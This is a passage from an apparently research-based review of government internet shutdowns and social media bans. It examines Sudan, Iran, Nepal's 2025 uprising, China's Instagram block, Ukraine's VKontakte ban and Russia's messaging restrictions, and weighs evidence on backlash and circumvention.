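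Egypt's internet shutdown in January 2011 is the classic case of one that backfired. According to research by Navid Hassanpour, summarised by Rydzak and colleagues, protest spread to new neighbourhoods and cities, led by people who did not depend on the internet to organise. President Hosni Mubarak resigned soon afterward.

Rydzak and colleagues examined daily records of protests and riots from January 2017 to May 2019 and found no such consistent pattern elsewhere in Africa. In Ethiopia, for example, one of the two days with the most simultaneous peaceful demonstrations came shortly before a social media block in December 2017, and the other came in the middle of it.

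Their most detailed case is Sudan. Protests over rising prices began in December 2018 and grew into a movement to remove President Omar al-Bashir. The authorities blocked social media for 68 days. Facebook's share of social media page views fell from an average of about 56% to less than 10%, so the block changed what people did online.

The block didn't stop the protests in Sudan. People held mass protests on 95 of the uprising's 113 days, and three of the four largest surges came during the block. Violence by protesters almost disappeared after some early riots, whereas in India, Rydzak found that shutdowns were associated with more violence by protesters.

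Organisation may explain the difference. The Sudanese Professionals Association, a group of 17 unions, already had experience running campaigns and could coordinate protests in the capital, Khartoum. Activists also used VPNs to reach people at home and abroad. But the authorities had blocked only social media, and only on some networks, so the case doesn't show that the movement could have managed as well without any internet.

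Lawyers challenged shutdowns in court in Cameroon, Chad, Togo, Uganda, Zimbabwe and Sudan, and Zimbabwe's high court declared one illegal. During a 93-day shutdown in Cameroon's English-speaking regions and a 16-month social media block in Chad, people who could still get online joined emigrants in hashtag campaigns to restore access. These campaigns count as backlash against the restrictions, whereas most of the street protests were about prices, elections or the ruler.

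The army removed Bashir in April 2019. Algeria's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, also lost power that year after trying to disrupt the internet around protests. But Bongo kept power in Gabon after the 2016 shutdown. Rulers in serious trouble are more likely to order shutdowns, so a ruler's fall after a shutdown is weak evidence that the shutdown caused it.

### Iran, 2019 to 2026

Iran's internet shutdowns have become longer and more complete. In the table, the earlier cases come from *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026), and the scale of the two 2026 shutdowns comes from *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026).

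| Date and length | Circumstances | How complete it was |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019, about 6 days | Protests over fuel prices | Near-total, with some access to domestic services |
| September 2022, about 2 weeks | Protests after the death of Mahsa Amini in custody | Mobile networks off at night, for roughly 100 hours in total, while fixed lines stayed on |
| June 2025, about 2 weeks | War with Israel | International traffic down by about 90% |
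| 8–25 January 2026 | Nationwide protests | Devices visible from abroad down by 98% |
| 1 March–26 May 2026, 86 days | War | Devices visible from abroad down by about 99% |

*The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) puts the last shutdown at 88 days. The difference may come from the starting date, since Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found signs of partial disruption on 28 February.

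Iran's shutdowns have also become harder to detect. Networks normally announce to the rest of the internet which addresses they can reach. In 2019 Iran withdrew many of these announcements, so outside observers could see the networks disappear. In 2022 and 2026 it left most of the announcements in place but discarded the traffic at a central gateway, so an observer who checked only the announcements would have seen little wrong.

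Counts of visible devices are also misleading. Before the January shutdown, scans from abroad found about 935,000 devices in Iran. After each reconnection in 2026, the count rose to roughly 3.6 times that number, but most of the additional devices were false replies sent by equipment at the gateway. The count shows the collapse in access more reliably than the recovery, though it measures devices rather than people.

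#### Deaths and evidence

The Iranian government said it restricted access in June 2025 to deter Israeli cyberattacks. That is a plausible reason in wartime, but it can't explain the shutdowns during protests in 2019 and 2022. According to Dyer and colleagues, leaked evidence indicates that the authorities waited for the 2019 protests to stop before reconnecting the country.

Security forces shot protesters and bystanders during that shutdown. Amnesty International, a human rights organisation, took six months to identify more than 300 people the security forces had killed, far more than were documented immediately afterward. Some witnesses had deleted their videos for fear of arrest, so evidence was still missing after service returned.

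Gohdes found no such concealment in Syria. The Iranian evidence is less systematic, since nobody knows how quickly Amnesty would have identified the victims with the internet on. But it directly shows a delay in reporting, which may be enough to protect a government from foreign pressure while the killing continues.

The toll in early 2026 was much higher and is even less certain, with estimates by 25 January ranging from about 6,500 to 36,500 deaths. The UN Human Rights Council condemned the killing of thousands of people. During the first days of the January shutdown, the authorities also cut domestic online services and landlines, so Iranians had trouble telling one another, as well as people abroad, what was happening.

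It is hard to tell how much the shutdown helped suppress the protests, because the shootings could have kept people at home even if the internet had been working. The authorities had disrupted service in protest areas from 29 December, but protests continued, and on 8 January they cut off the whole country.

#### Costs, circumvention and the situation now

In 2022 Iran's government left fixed-line internet on, partly to limit the economic cost. It can now cut the country off from the global internet for months, helped by the National Information Network, a state-controlled domestic network that can keep government and critical services running. This reduces the disruption to the state but does much less for businesses with foreign customers or families with relatives abroad.

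Many people still found ways around the restrictions. Aceto and colleagues report that millions of Iranians kept partial access to the global internet in June 2025. In January 2026, some used Starlink, a satellite internet service, or apps that pass messages directly between nearby devices. Satellite connections avoid Iran's central gateway, so measurements taken there can't show how many people use them.

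Circumvention has also become a security problem for Iran's government. In September 2026 the first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said that filtering was undermining the state's control over online security, and that the country had felt the consequences during its recent wars. Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета* reported that mass use of VPNs was part of the problem, and that the authorities had restored international access to its level before the latest restrictions.

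That earlier level was already heavily censored. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reports that in June, a month after reconnection, users described slower connections and trouble reaching Instagram and TikTok even through VPNs. Freedom House has since lowered Iran's internet freedom score from 13 to 9 out of 100, the same score as China and Myanmar, according to Radio Farda's *فریدام هاوس*.

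### Why these results differ from India's

Schiller found that local internet shutdowns in India increased riots, but Fertig found that a national one in Myanmar reduced demonstrations. One difference is that Myanmar's army cut mobile data everywhere, while India's local shutdowns often leave people some internet access. Sudan's partial block left people with other ways to communicate, and the protests continued.

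The length of a shutdown matters too, though a longer one may either help or hinder protesters. A typical Indian shutdown is long enough to cause confusion but gives people little time to find other ways to organise, whereas Sudanese protesters had more than two months to adapt. But a long shutdown can also wear people down, particularly if they lose their income.

The use of force is the biggest obstacle to the comparison. Schiller measured riots, while Gohdes measured killings by the state, so "violence" means different things in the two studies. Fear of soldiers can also keep people off the streets, making a shutdown look successful. Within India, Kashmir is the closest match to these cases and poses the same problem for researchers.

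## Nepal's social media ban of September 2025

In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media and messaging services, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned five days later. Kharel (2025), in *Lessons from Nepal on the High Cost of Controlling Online Expression*, blamed the ban for setting off the events that left the country without a government.

Most of the shutdowns in Syria, Myanmar and Iran came during a war or an uprising, so it is hard to tell how much backlash the shutdowns themselves caused. In Nepal the mass protest followed the ban, which makes the case more useful for studying backlash.

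### From a registration rule to a new government

The ban enforced a November 2023 directive that required social media companies to register with the communications ministry, set up a contact point in Nepal, and appoint one officer to handle complaints and another to oversee self-regulation. They also had to remove illegal content and help with criminal investigations. According to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal pushes Meta to register amid tougher social media rules* (2025), only three platforms had registered by April 2025, and Facebook had ignored repeated requests.

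On 17 August 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that platforms must register before operating in Nepal. Later that month the cabinet gave them seven days to register (Committee to Protect Journalists, *Nepal orders ban on major social media platforms*, 2025).

The deadline expired on 4 September, and the ministry told the telecom regulator to have the unregistered services blocked. The Internet Society's *Content blocking in Nepal 3 September 2025* gives the full list, which includes Facebook, Messenger, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube, X, Signal and Discord, as well as services that probably had few users in Nepal, such as Rumble and Zalo. TikTok, Viber and three smaller services had registered and stayed available. Telegram had been unavailable since July, when the government blocked it over fraud and money laundering.

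The pressure had some effect on Meta, the largest company, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On the afternoon of the ban, Meta asked the ministry which documents it needed to register, and the ministry replied within five minutes, according to Republica's *Meta seeks registration details in Nepal after government's ban decision* (2025). The ban ended too soon to show whether Meta would have registered.

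On Monday 8 September thousands of people, many of them students, marched on parliament in Kathmandu. Nieman Reports' *Generation Discord* reports that the crowd overran a lightly guarded police barrier and some protesters threw bricks. The authorities announced a curfew that few people heard about, and police then opened fire. Nineteen protesters died that day, 17 of them in Kathmandu.

The government reversed the ban that night, according to The Diplomat's *Nepal's Uprising* (2025). The Internet Society dates the ministry's reversal to 9 September and says the block lasted five days and six hours.

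Much larger crowds came out on 9 September. They set fire to parliament, the Supreme Court, politicians' homes and Singha Durbar, the main government complex. Oli resigned, and army helicopters rescued political leaders. On 12 September Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, became interim prime minister with a mandate to hold elections.

#### How many people died

Reports of 19 deaths cover only the first day. Kharel gave a toll of 51 by 12 September, and The Diplomat gave 72 in October. The best count comes from the official inquiry led by a retired judge, Gauri Bahadur Karki. It found 76 deaths, attributing 22 to 8 September and 54 to 9 September, according to Nepal News' *Commission under fire for "one-sided" report on Gen-Z unrest* (2026). Some later accounts give 77, including IANS's *Nepal* (2026). The first day's toll may have risen from 19 to 22 because some of the wounded died later.

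Fifty-four people, about 70% of all those killed, died on the second day, after the government had backed down the day before. Security forces shot 20 of them, and the other 34 died in the arson and rioting.

### Did the ban cause the uprising?

Nepalis had many reasons to protest before the government blocked Facebook. The country had gone through 14 governments since becoming a republic in 2008, with the same ageing leaders taking turns in office. By some estimates, 1,500 to 3,000 people leave Nepal each day, many because they can't find work, and money that migrants send home makes up about a quarter of the economy.

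In the weeks before the ban, people directed these complaints at politicians' children. Posts tagged "nepo kid" showed them with designer handbags and on expensive holidays, and contrasted this with the lives of ordinary Nepalis. Organisers told Nieman Reports that they took the idea from a similar campaign in the Philippines. Some observers think the posts pushed Oli into enforcing the registration rule when he did. If so, the ban was partly a response to discontent, and the case is less clear evidence that the ban provoked the backlash than the order of events suggests.

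Participants put corruption first when explaining the protests. One of the Discord groups where they planned the march was called YouthAgainstCorruption. Icchya Thapa, who took half a day off work to join, was angry about a system that made the rich richer, according to *Nepal's youth revolt, a year later* (Tuladhar and Singh, 2026). Tanuja Pandey, a climate activist who became one of the organisers, said, "It wasn't a deep political awakening at first, it was an algorithm." The marchers demanded an end to corruption and the lifting of the ban, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Nepal* (2026), and the official inquiry named corruption and the ban as causes of the protests.

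People had long complained about corruption, but they had no obvious moment to march until the ban. It affected millions of people on the same day, a Thursday, which made the following Monday a natural choice. Ayush Basyal, a student who helped organise the protest, said his group held mock protests over the weekend.

The ban also hurt people who may have had little interest in politics. Families with someone working abroad relied on WhatsApp and Messenger for calls, and emigrants were furious at losing contact with home. Small businesses that sold through social media stalled. None of these people had broken the registration rule. Mishra and Jawed (2025) argue in *Connectivity Without Access* that the Supreme Court wanted to make the companies accountable, and that blocking 26 services at once went far beyond that.

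The turnout gives a rough idea of how much the ban mattered. *Nepal's Gen-Z Protest and Violence* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the organisers expected fewer than a thousand people when they asked for permission to march. Several thousand came. The ban may have brought out the rest. But the organisers could also have underestimated the anger about corruption, or given a low number to get their permit, so there is no good way of telling how many people marched because of the ban.

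#### From a march to a revolt

The ban is a much weaker explanation for the second day's protests. The crowds grew after the government lifted it, and older people joined them, because by then the police had killed young protesters, some of them in school uniform.

The Diplomat adds that footage of the shootings spread rapidly as the platforms came back, so lifting the ban may have helped the revolt to spread. In its view, people would have taken to the streets over the killings even without the internet, though more slowly and in smaller numbers. This judgement is plausible but not based on measurement. TikTok had been available throughout the ban, so the footage could also have spread there.

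Poor policing mattered too. Intelligence officials had warned at a security meeting on 7 September that the protest could escalate (Poudel 2026, *Leaked Gen Z revolt probe report*). If the police had held the barrier without shooting anyone, Oli might well have stayed in office through the week.

Oli's party and part of its coalition partner, the Nepali Congress, call the second day's violence a planned conspiracy. Nepal's National Human Rights Commission was also suspicious of one group of organisers, who had arranged for ambulances before a supposedly small and peaceful march. A member of the official inquiry told Poudel that it had found no evidence of the alleged organised infiltration, although the arsonists had used strikingly similar methods in different places. Sharma notes that critics considered the inquiry one-sided, and it barely examined the second day, so it can't rule out a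 plan. If the violence was planned, the ban explains even less of the government's fall.

On this evidence, the ban probably set the date of the march and made it larger. The shootings then turned it into a revolt because so many people already despised the political class.

### Why the TikTok ban of 2023 passed quietly

Nepal's government had earlier blocked TikTok, from 13 November 2023 until August 2024, saying that the app disrupted social harmony. That block led to plenty of public argument but no uprising.

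Khatiwada, Ciuba and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Social Media*, surveyed 108 Nepali TikTok users just after the ban ended. Most were sceptical of the ban but passively accepted it. Many moved to other platforms, and some dedicated users kept using TikTok despite the block. Respondents also had mixed feelings about the app and worried about the quality of its content. The sample is small, and an online survey of people who still used TikTok in August 2024 would miss anyone who had given it up for good. Still, the finding that most users accepted the ban fits the absence of large protests.

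| | TikTok ban, 2023–24 | Ban of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services blocked | TikTok | 26, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube |
| Users | About 2.2 million | 14.3 million on Facebook alone |
| Main alternatives | Facebook, Instagram, YouTube | TikTok, Viber |
| Official reason | Disruption of social harmony | Failure to register |
| Length | About nine months | Five days |
| How it ended | TikTok agreed to follow local rules | The government backed down |

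The comparison shows that banning a social network doesn't always make Nepalis revolt. The older grievances weren't enough by themselves either. Nepal had corrupt politicians in 2023 too, and Khatiwada and colleagues cite figures that put money from abroad at 26.6% of the economy that year, so emigration was already part of everyday life.

It is harder to say which difference mattered most, because they all changed together. The breadth of the 2025 ban is a strong candidate. When only TikTok was banned, people could watch similar videos on Instagram or YouTube and still call relatives on WhatsApp. The 2025 ban blocked the obvious substitutes too. Viber still worked, but a mother in Nepal and a son in Qatar would both have had to install it. Contact with family surely matters more to most people than short videos, so losing it should provoke more reactance.

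The political mood had also changed. The 2025 ban came during an online campaign against politicians' families, so it looked like an attempt to silence the campaign, whether or not it was one. The 2023 ban had no such obvious beneficiary, although people speculated that foreign pressure or internal politics motivated it.

The government may also have drawn the wrong lesson from the earlier ban. TikTok came back after its owner, ByteDance, agreed to follow local rules, so officials had reason to think that a block would make other companies comply. Because TikTok had then registered, it stayed online in September 2025, when protesters used it to organise.

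### How people stayed in touch

Within hours of the ban, many young Nepalis had turned to VPNs or TikTok, according to Kharel. The government had asked people not to use VPNs, citing security risks. Slogans such as "We won't logout of democracy" went viral on Instagram before the march, although Instagram was on the blocked list.

The most widely quoted number, an 8,000% increase in VPN sign-ups, comes from a single company, Proton VPN (2026). NDTV's *8,000% Spike In VPN Sign-Ups In Nepal After Social Media Ban* reports that the increase had passed 500% early on and 6,000% by the third day. An 8,000% increase means 81 times the usual number, so the percentage can't show how many people got round the ban unless the usual number is known. If 100 people a day normally signed up, for example, the increase would bring that to 8,100 a day, which is a lot for one company but a tiny share of Nepal's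 Facebook users.

A surge in VPN sign-ups also does not mean that a government is in danger. Two governments survived such surges in the same year. Proton recorded increases of 14,000% in Papua New Guinea, when the government blocked Facebook as a test, and 35,000% in Afghanistan, after a shutdown by the Taliban.

YouTube traffic from Nepal fell between 6 and 9 September, according to Google's figures, so internet providers did enforce the block. Some of that drop may come from people who switched to a VPN, which made them appear to be outside Nepal. The number of people who got around the block is uncertain, and could be anywhere from a few enthusiasts to most young people in Kathmandu.

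#### The part played by Discord

Organisers planned much of the march on Discord, a chat service popular with video game players. They shared QR codes that linked to their groups. Thousands of people, many of them anonymous, used the groups to discuss what to bring and what to do if the police attacked, and some asked how to make petrol bombs.

Accounts differ on whether Discord was blocked. According to Nieman Reports, it escaped the initial crackdown, but it was on the official list, and both Kharel and the Internet Society count it among the blocked services. Internet providers may have been slow to block it, or its users may have used VPNs.

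Discord became better known after the ban. The organisers' main group there reached its limit of 10,000 members, and others followed the discussions live on YouTube. On 10 September participants held a poll on who should lead the country, and after a very long session the organisers settled on Sushila Karki. The president and the army supported the choice.

A Discord discussion was an odd way to pick a prime minister. The ten thousand participants were a tiny fraction of a population of nearly 30 million, and they included emigrants and hardly anyone over 35. Discord let a fairly small group make decisions quickly, but the group still depended on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook to reach the wider public.

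### The registration rule and the government since 2025

The political consequences have lasted much longer than the ban. Nepal voted on 5 March 2026, and the Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded only in 2022, won nearly two-thirds of the seats. Balendra Shah, a rapper and former mayor of Kathmandu whose name had come up in the Discord debates, became prime minister. He now handles much of the government's communication through a personal Facebook page, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Balendra Shah's Facebook page used to hold power to account* (2026).

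The new government has had less success in settling who was responsible for the deaths. The official inquiry recommended prosecuting Oli, the former home minister Ramesh Lekhak and the former police chief for criminal negligence. The authorities arrested Oli and Lekhak soon after Shah took office, but the Supreme Court ordered their release within days. In May 2026 the Human Rights Commission called for further investigation of people involved in the second day's violence, including 17 governing-party members of parliament. Injured protesters and bereaved families say the government has not delivered the medical care and jobs it promised, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Gen Z uprising reshaped Nepal's politics* (2026).

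Nepal has partly abandoned its plans to control social media. Oli's government had introduced a social media bill that would have put tougher rules into law, including fines of up to 10 million rupees (about $71,000) for platforms that disobeyed. The bill was stalled in parliament when the ban began. Karki's interim government decided to withdraw it, and the upper house agreed unanimously on 9 February 2026 (Himal Press, *Upper house endorses proposal to withdraw Social Media Bill*, 2026).

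Withdrawing the bill did not repeal the 2023 directive, which was the actual basis for the ban. In June 2026 Shah's government also made registration compulsory for streaming services under amended broadcasting rules, according to the Nepali news site Online Khabar. A new advertising policy covers influencers and AI-generated adverts. In July the communications minister said the government did not intend to control the media through a cyber law, according to Peoples' Review's *No plan to silence media through cyber law* (2026). In September the same minister told parliament that the government would check the accuracy of social media posts.

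Voters seem to have punished the politicians behind the ban without ending the state's interest in regulating platforms. The method has changed, and none of these newer measures takes a popular service away from its users. The ban lasted five days, which was too short to have much effect on the misinformation, hate speech and fraud that Oli's government said it wanted to reduce.

### Azerbaijan, October 2026

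Azerbaijan restricted some of the same platforms a year later, but the protests there began before the restrictions. In late September 2026 the government approved school uniform rules that prohibited items "inconsistent with the principle of secularism", and schools began turning away girls who wore hijabs. Pupils protested in the capital, Baku, and other cities, and police detained 37 people in Baku on 12 October, according to Meduza's *Schools in Azerbaijan are barring girls who wear hijabs from class* (2026).

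Users in Azerbaijan then began to lose access to TikTok and Instagram, the country's two most popular social networks. TechRadar's *Azerbaijan blocks TikTok, Instagram, and X amid growing protests over hijab rules* reported on 13 October that NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, had confirmed that several providers had restricted both services and X. Times.am's *ՇՏեղեկատվական գրոհներ արտասահմանից․ Ադրբեջանում սահմանափակում են Telegram-ն ու TikTok-ը* (2026) reports that the media regulator spoke of information attacks from abroad, and also lists Telegram among the restricted services.

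Nepal's ban gave people a new reason to march, but Azerbaijani pupils already had a reason and had begun to organise. Backlash is therefore much harder to detect in Azerbaijan, because the arrests and the uniform rules could also explain any change in the protests after 12 October.

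## Blocked social networks in China and Ukraine

Nepal's ban ended after five days, so its users never had to adjust to life without Facebook. China has blocked Instagram since 2014, and Ukraine blocked VKontakte, a Russian network much like Facebook, in 2017. Researchers tracked what users did in both countries, and the results seem to conflict. In China, the block prompted millions of people to get a VPN, and some then explored sites that the government had censored for years. In Ukraine, almost everyone found a way around the block, but people still used VKontakte much less.

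### Instagram in China, 2014

On 26 September 2014 protesters in Hong Kong began sit-ins over changes to the electoral system. Three days later China suddenly blocked Instagram, apparently to keep pictures of police using tear gas from spreading on the mainland. Instagram was one of the 100 most downloaded iPhone apps there, and its users rarely discussed politics.

The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts collected 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October 2014 that were tagged with locations in mainland China. Anyone still posting from the mainland after China blocked Instagram was presumably using a VPN or something similar. After the block, the average number of people in the sample posting each day fell by almost half, from 6,368 to 3,376. The remaining 53% was still surprisingly high, because earlier studies had estimated that only 3–15% of Chinese internet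 users got around censorship.

Many of those who stayed seem to have got their VPN that day. An app called VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China on 28 September to the sixth on 29 September. Rankings show the timing of downloads well, but not their number. Hobbs and Roberts estimated that 8 to 16 million people evaded the block to keep using Instagram. The higher figure is rough because it assumes that about 5% of Chinese internet users had been on Instagram, a share taken from survey data about Facebook.

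Once people had a VPN for Instagram, they could also reach other blocked sites. Hobbs and Roberts call this the gateway effect. On the day of the Instagram block, mainland sign-ups to Twitter, which China had blocked since 2009, jumped by more than 600%. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages rose by about 160,000. People looked up pages on Tiananmen Square and Communist Party leaders, among others, according to an Open Technology Fund interview about the study. The fund pays for anti-censorship software.

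The new Twitter users were not already dissidents when they joined. Almost 80% of the accounts they first followed were about entertainment, the arts or sport. They showed little interest in the Hong Kong protests on their first day, but by the second day they were discussing the protests about as much as other Twitter users in China.

The block probably led people to join Twitter who would not have joined just to follow the protests. Sign-ups jumped on the day of the block, not when the protests began, and there was no similar jump in Hong Kong itself. Wikipedia readers also looked up old subjects, such as the 1989 crackdown and the list of websites China blocks, which long-standing VPN users would probably have read about already. The Wikipedia figures are the weakest part of the evidence, because they count readers of Chinese anywhere in the world.

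The gateway effect can occur without backlash. People only wanted to keep doing what they had done the day before the block. They did not have to resent it or find Instagram more attractive because of it, as reactance theory would predict. Instagram also lost users overall.

The political effect was small for each person but lasted for years. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, Hobbs and Roberts checked when the Chinese-language Twitter users discussing his death had joined. About three times as many as expected had signed up in the week after the Instagram block. Total sign-ups had risen about sixfold that week, so people who joined then were roughly half as likely as ordinary new users to discuss Liu, but there were enough of them to raise the total.

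The Chinese government made VPNs harder to use in the months after the block, though it is unclear whether this was a response to the new users. The gateway effect has also appeared without a new block. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that the outbreak led more people to bypass censorship to get news, and that they then read about unrelated subjects the government had long censored.

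### Free access for students in Beijing

Instagram's users had just lost something they used every day. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) studied the more common situation, in which people have lived with censorship for years and aren't in the habit of using what is blocked.

From 2015 to 2017, Chen and Yang ran an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing, although a Stanford summary, SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, gives the number as 1,400. They randomly assigned students to a control group, which kept its ordinary censored internet, or a treatment group, which got a free tool for bypassing censorship for 18 months. They also encouraged some of the treated students to visit blocked Western news sites for four months. They recorded which foreign websites the treated students visited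 and surveyed the participants repeatedly.

Free access alone had very little effect. Nearly half the students never used the tool, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked news sites. Price can't explain this, since the tool was free.

Encouragement led the students to read foreign news, and they kept reading it after the encouragement stopped. According to the American Economic Association, these students knew more about current events, were more pessimistic about the economy and more sceptical of the government, and were more likely to plan to leave China. So their earlier lack of interest was not fixed. They may not have known what the blocked sites contained, or may have assumed it wasn't worth reading, and Yang said that "we need to tell people where to look."

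Low demand therefore helps sustain censorship, because a government can tolerate some leaks if few people look for blocked information. The students passed on only a little of what they learned. Chen and Yang put these results into a simple model, which suggested that Chinese censorship could survive even if many citizens got uncensored access.

That prediction is less certain than the experiment's results, because university students in Beijing are not typical of China's population and the model describes ordinary times. The COVID-19 findings suggest that demand can rise quickly in a crisis, when a government has the most to fear from it.

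### VKontakte in Ukraine, 2017

On 15 May 2017, Ukrainian President Petro Poroshenko signed a decree blocking the Russian social networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki, along with other Russian online services. Ukraine had been at war with Russian-backed separatists since 2014, and officials said that Russia used the networks for propaganda and intelligence-gathering (Sukhankin, 2017, *Ukraine Blocks Russian Social Networks*). VKontakte was one of Ukraine's most popular websites, with 16 million Ukrainian users according to its owner (The Moscow Times, 2017). Ukrainians could still legally use it through a VPN.

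In *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship* (2022), Golovchenko studied how users responded to Ukraine's ban on VKontakte. The ban had no effect in Crimea because Russia had annexed it in 2014. Golovchenko compared users there with users up to 50 km to the north, where internet providers had to enforce the ban, and measured activity by the number of posts on users' own pages, or "walls". This difference-in-differences design is fairly convincing because posting had followed similar trends on both sides of the boundary before the ban, and few ordinary users saw the ban coming.

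Golovchenko reports on The Journal of Politics blog that at least 90% of users in the blocked area were still logging on a month or more after the ban, but they posted much less than before. Surprisingly, posting fell just as much among pro-Russian users as among pro-Ukrainian ones. If people had been reacting to the politics of the ban, pro-Russian users should have made more effort to defy it. Golovchenko concludes that convenience mattered more. The few seconds it took to turn on a VPN were enough to make people visit less often.

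This result also shows that the share of users who get round a block is a poor measure of circumvention. Suppose 100 people each post ten times a month, making 1,000 posts. After a block, 90 of them get a VPN but post only four times each. Ninety per cent of the users have escaped the block, but only 360 posts, or 36%, remain. A government worried about the amount of propaganda should care more about the share of posts that remain.

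The Journal of Politics replicated Golovchenko's analysis, which makes a calculation error unlikely but does not test whether Crimea is a good comparison. Crimeans presumably had friends across the boundary, and may have posted less once those friends became less active. If so, the ban's true effect would be larger than the estimate.

#### Activity and influence

A fall in posting on VKontakte does not prove that Russian propaganda had less influence. Wall posts do not show what people read, what they send in private messages or what they believe. Someone who has stopped posting may still read the site or get the same stories from television.

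In 2018, Ukrainian analysts working for NATO's strategic communications centre examined more than 300,000 Ukrainian VKontakte profiles. *Two important results of Ukraine's ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (Euromaidan Press, 2019) reports that the number of active users had fallen to about a third of its earlier level, and that those who remained were more closely connected, more radical and more hostile to Ukraine.

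The most natural explanation is that moderate users left and committed ones stayed, but this fits poorly with Golovchenko's finding that the ban affected both political camps equally. The two analyses cover different periods, so the camps may have behaved alike in the first weeks but differently over a year. The users who stayed may also have become more radical once they had fewer people to disagree with. Either way, a ban may cut off most of the casual audience while leaving a smaller group that is harder to influence.

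*Information control on YouTube during Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, a later paper that Golovchenko co-wrote, looked more directly at displacement by examining over 12 million comments on 40 Russian-language channels. In 2022 YouTube banned Russian state-affiliated channels worldwide, so users could not reach them with a VPN. The paper found that activity on the banned channels ended, but users moved to channels with similar views, where engagement increased.

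The European Union's ban on Russian state media that year seems to have caused less displacement. In a sample of 677,780 tweets, pro-Russian output by EU users fell by a modest 13.6% compared with users outside the EU, and other suppliers of pro-Russian content did not fill the gap. This is better evidence of reduced influence than a count of visits to the banned sites, because it measures what people said elsewhere after the ban.

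#### Public reaction

Ukrainians were divided over the VKontakte ban. Some angrily called it censorship, while others asked why the government had taken so long (Coynash, 2017). Coynash also pointed out that the ban had a drawback for Ukraine itself, since the blocked sites often contained evidence of Russia's military involvement in the east. A photograph in Freedom House's *Should Ukraine Drop Sanctions against Russian Tech Companies?* shows a protest in Kyiv over the ban.

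Opposition to the ban never grew into anything like Nepal's uprising. Poroshenko lost the 2019 election, but his successor, Volodymyr Zelensky, extended the sanctions on VKontakte for three years in May 2020. Most voters probably at least tolerate a policy that survives a change of government, though its survival is little evidence of how many actively support it.

### When people bother to get round a block

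Hobbs and Roberts expected gateway effects to be strongest when a block is sudden, the service is hard to replace and people run little risk of punishment. Golovchenko expected a ban to reduce activity if it really slowed access, if users could switch to a similar service and if the banned service was already well known. The cases differ on several of these points:

| | Instagram in China | Blocked news for Beijing students | VKontakte in Ukraine |
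|---|---|---|---|
| Habit before the block | Strong | Very weak | Strong |
| Substitutes | No close one | Domestic news and social media | Facebook and other networks |
| Effort needed | Finding and using a VPN | Very little, since the tool was free | Finding and using a VPN |
| Outside threat | Not a major part of the case | Not a major part of the case | War with Russian-backed forces |
| Response | About half the daily users stayed, and some reached other censored sites | Little use without encouragement | Most people still logged on but posted much less |

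The Chinese and Ukrainian blocks had more similar effects than they first appear to. Hobbs and Roberts counted people who posted on a given day, so someone who went from posting daily to posting weekly would be missing from their count on most days. Golovchenko's 90% includes people who logged on only occasionally. Both blocks sharply reduced use, but many people kept some access.

People seem to get a VPN mainly when they are already in the habit of using the blocked site. In China, the Instagram users who stayed had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left. The Beijing students had no such ties to foreign news sites, and most ignored a free tool for reaching them. Once people have a VPN, how often they use it is affected by the quality of the substitutes and the effort each visit takes. A Ukrainian whose friends were also on Facebook had little reason to keep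 turning on a VPN for VKontakte.

A gateway effect also depends on what else a VPN lets people reach. In China, a VPN gave users access to Twitter, Facebook and censored history, and today it also gives them access to the foreign chatbots that China blocks. Ukrainians could already reach most of the internet, so a VPN mainly restored their access to the newly blocked Russian sites. Golovchenko did not test for a gateway effect in Ukraine, but there is little reason to expect a large one.

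The threat from Russia probably affected the ban's legitimacy more than it affected people's use of VKontakte. Pro-Russian users, who were presumably less worried about Russia, cut back as much as everyone else. But the war gave Ukraine's government a reason for the ban that many voters could accept, and Nepal's government had no comparable reason.

### Russia's restrictions on WhatsApp and Telegram

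Golovchenko predicted that activity would also fall if Russia blocked a major foreign network. Russia has since tried this on a much larger scale. It had failed to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018, and a law that took effect the next year made telecom companies install filtering equipment controlled by the state regulator, Roskomnadzor, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet censorship* (2026). Roskomnadzor began restricting WhatsApp in stages in late 2025 and slowing Telegram in February 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* that by June neither app worked in Russia without a VPN.

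The government promoted a ready substitute, the messaging app Max from the Russian technology company VK, and in July the main mobile networks stopped charging for the data it uses, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026).

In March 2026, Russians downloaded the five most popular VPNs 9.2 million times from Google's app store, 14 times the number in March 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026). Some people will have downloaded several, because Roskomnadzor keeps blocking VPNs. Use of the restricted apps fell anyway. Antipov's figures show that between January and May, WhatsApp's daily audience fell by 43%, to 25.6 million, and Telegram's by 49%, to 40.2 million, while Max's rose by 37%, to 68.6 million.

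Most Telegram users kept some access but used it much less often, which resembles Golovchenko's finding. Telegram's monthly audience fell by 17% in a year, from 90.8 to 75.7 million, but the share of people aged 12 and over who used it on an average day fell from 55.3% to 28.7%, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Две трети рекламодателей сохранят приоритет Telegram до конца года* (2026).

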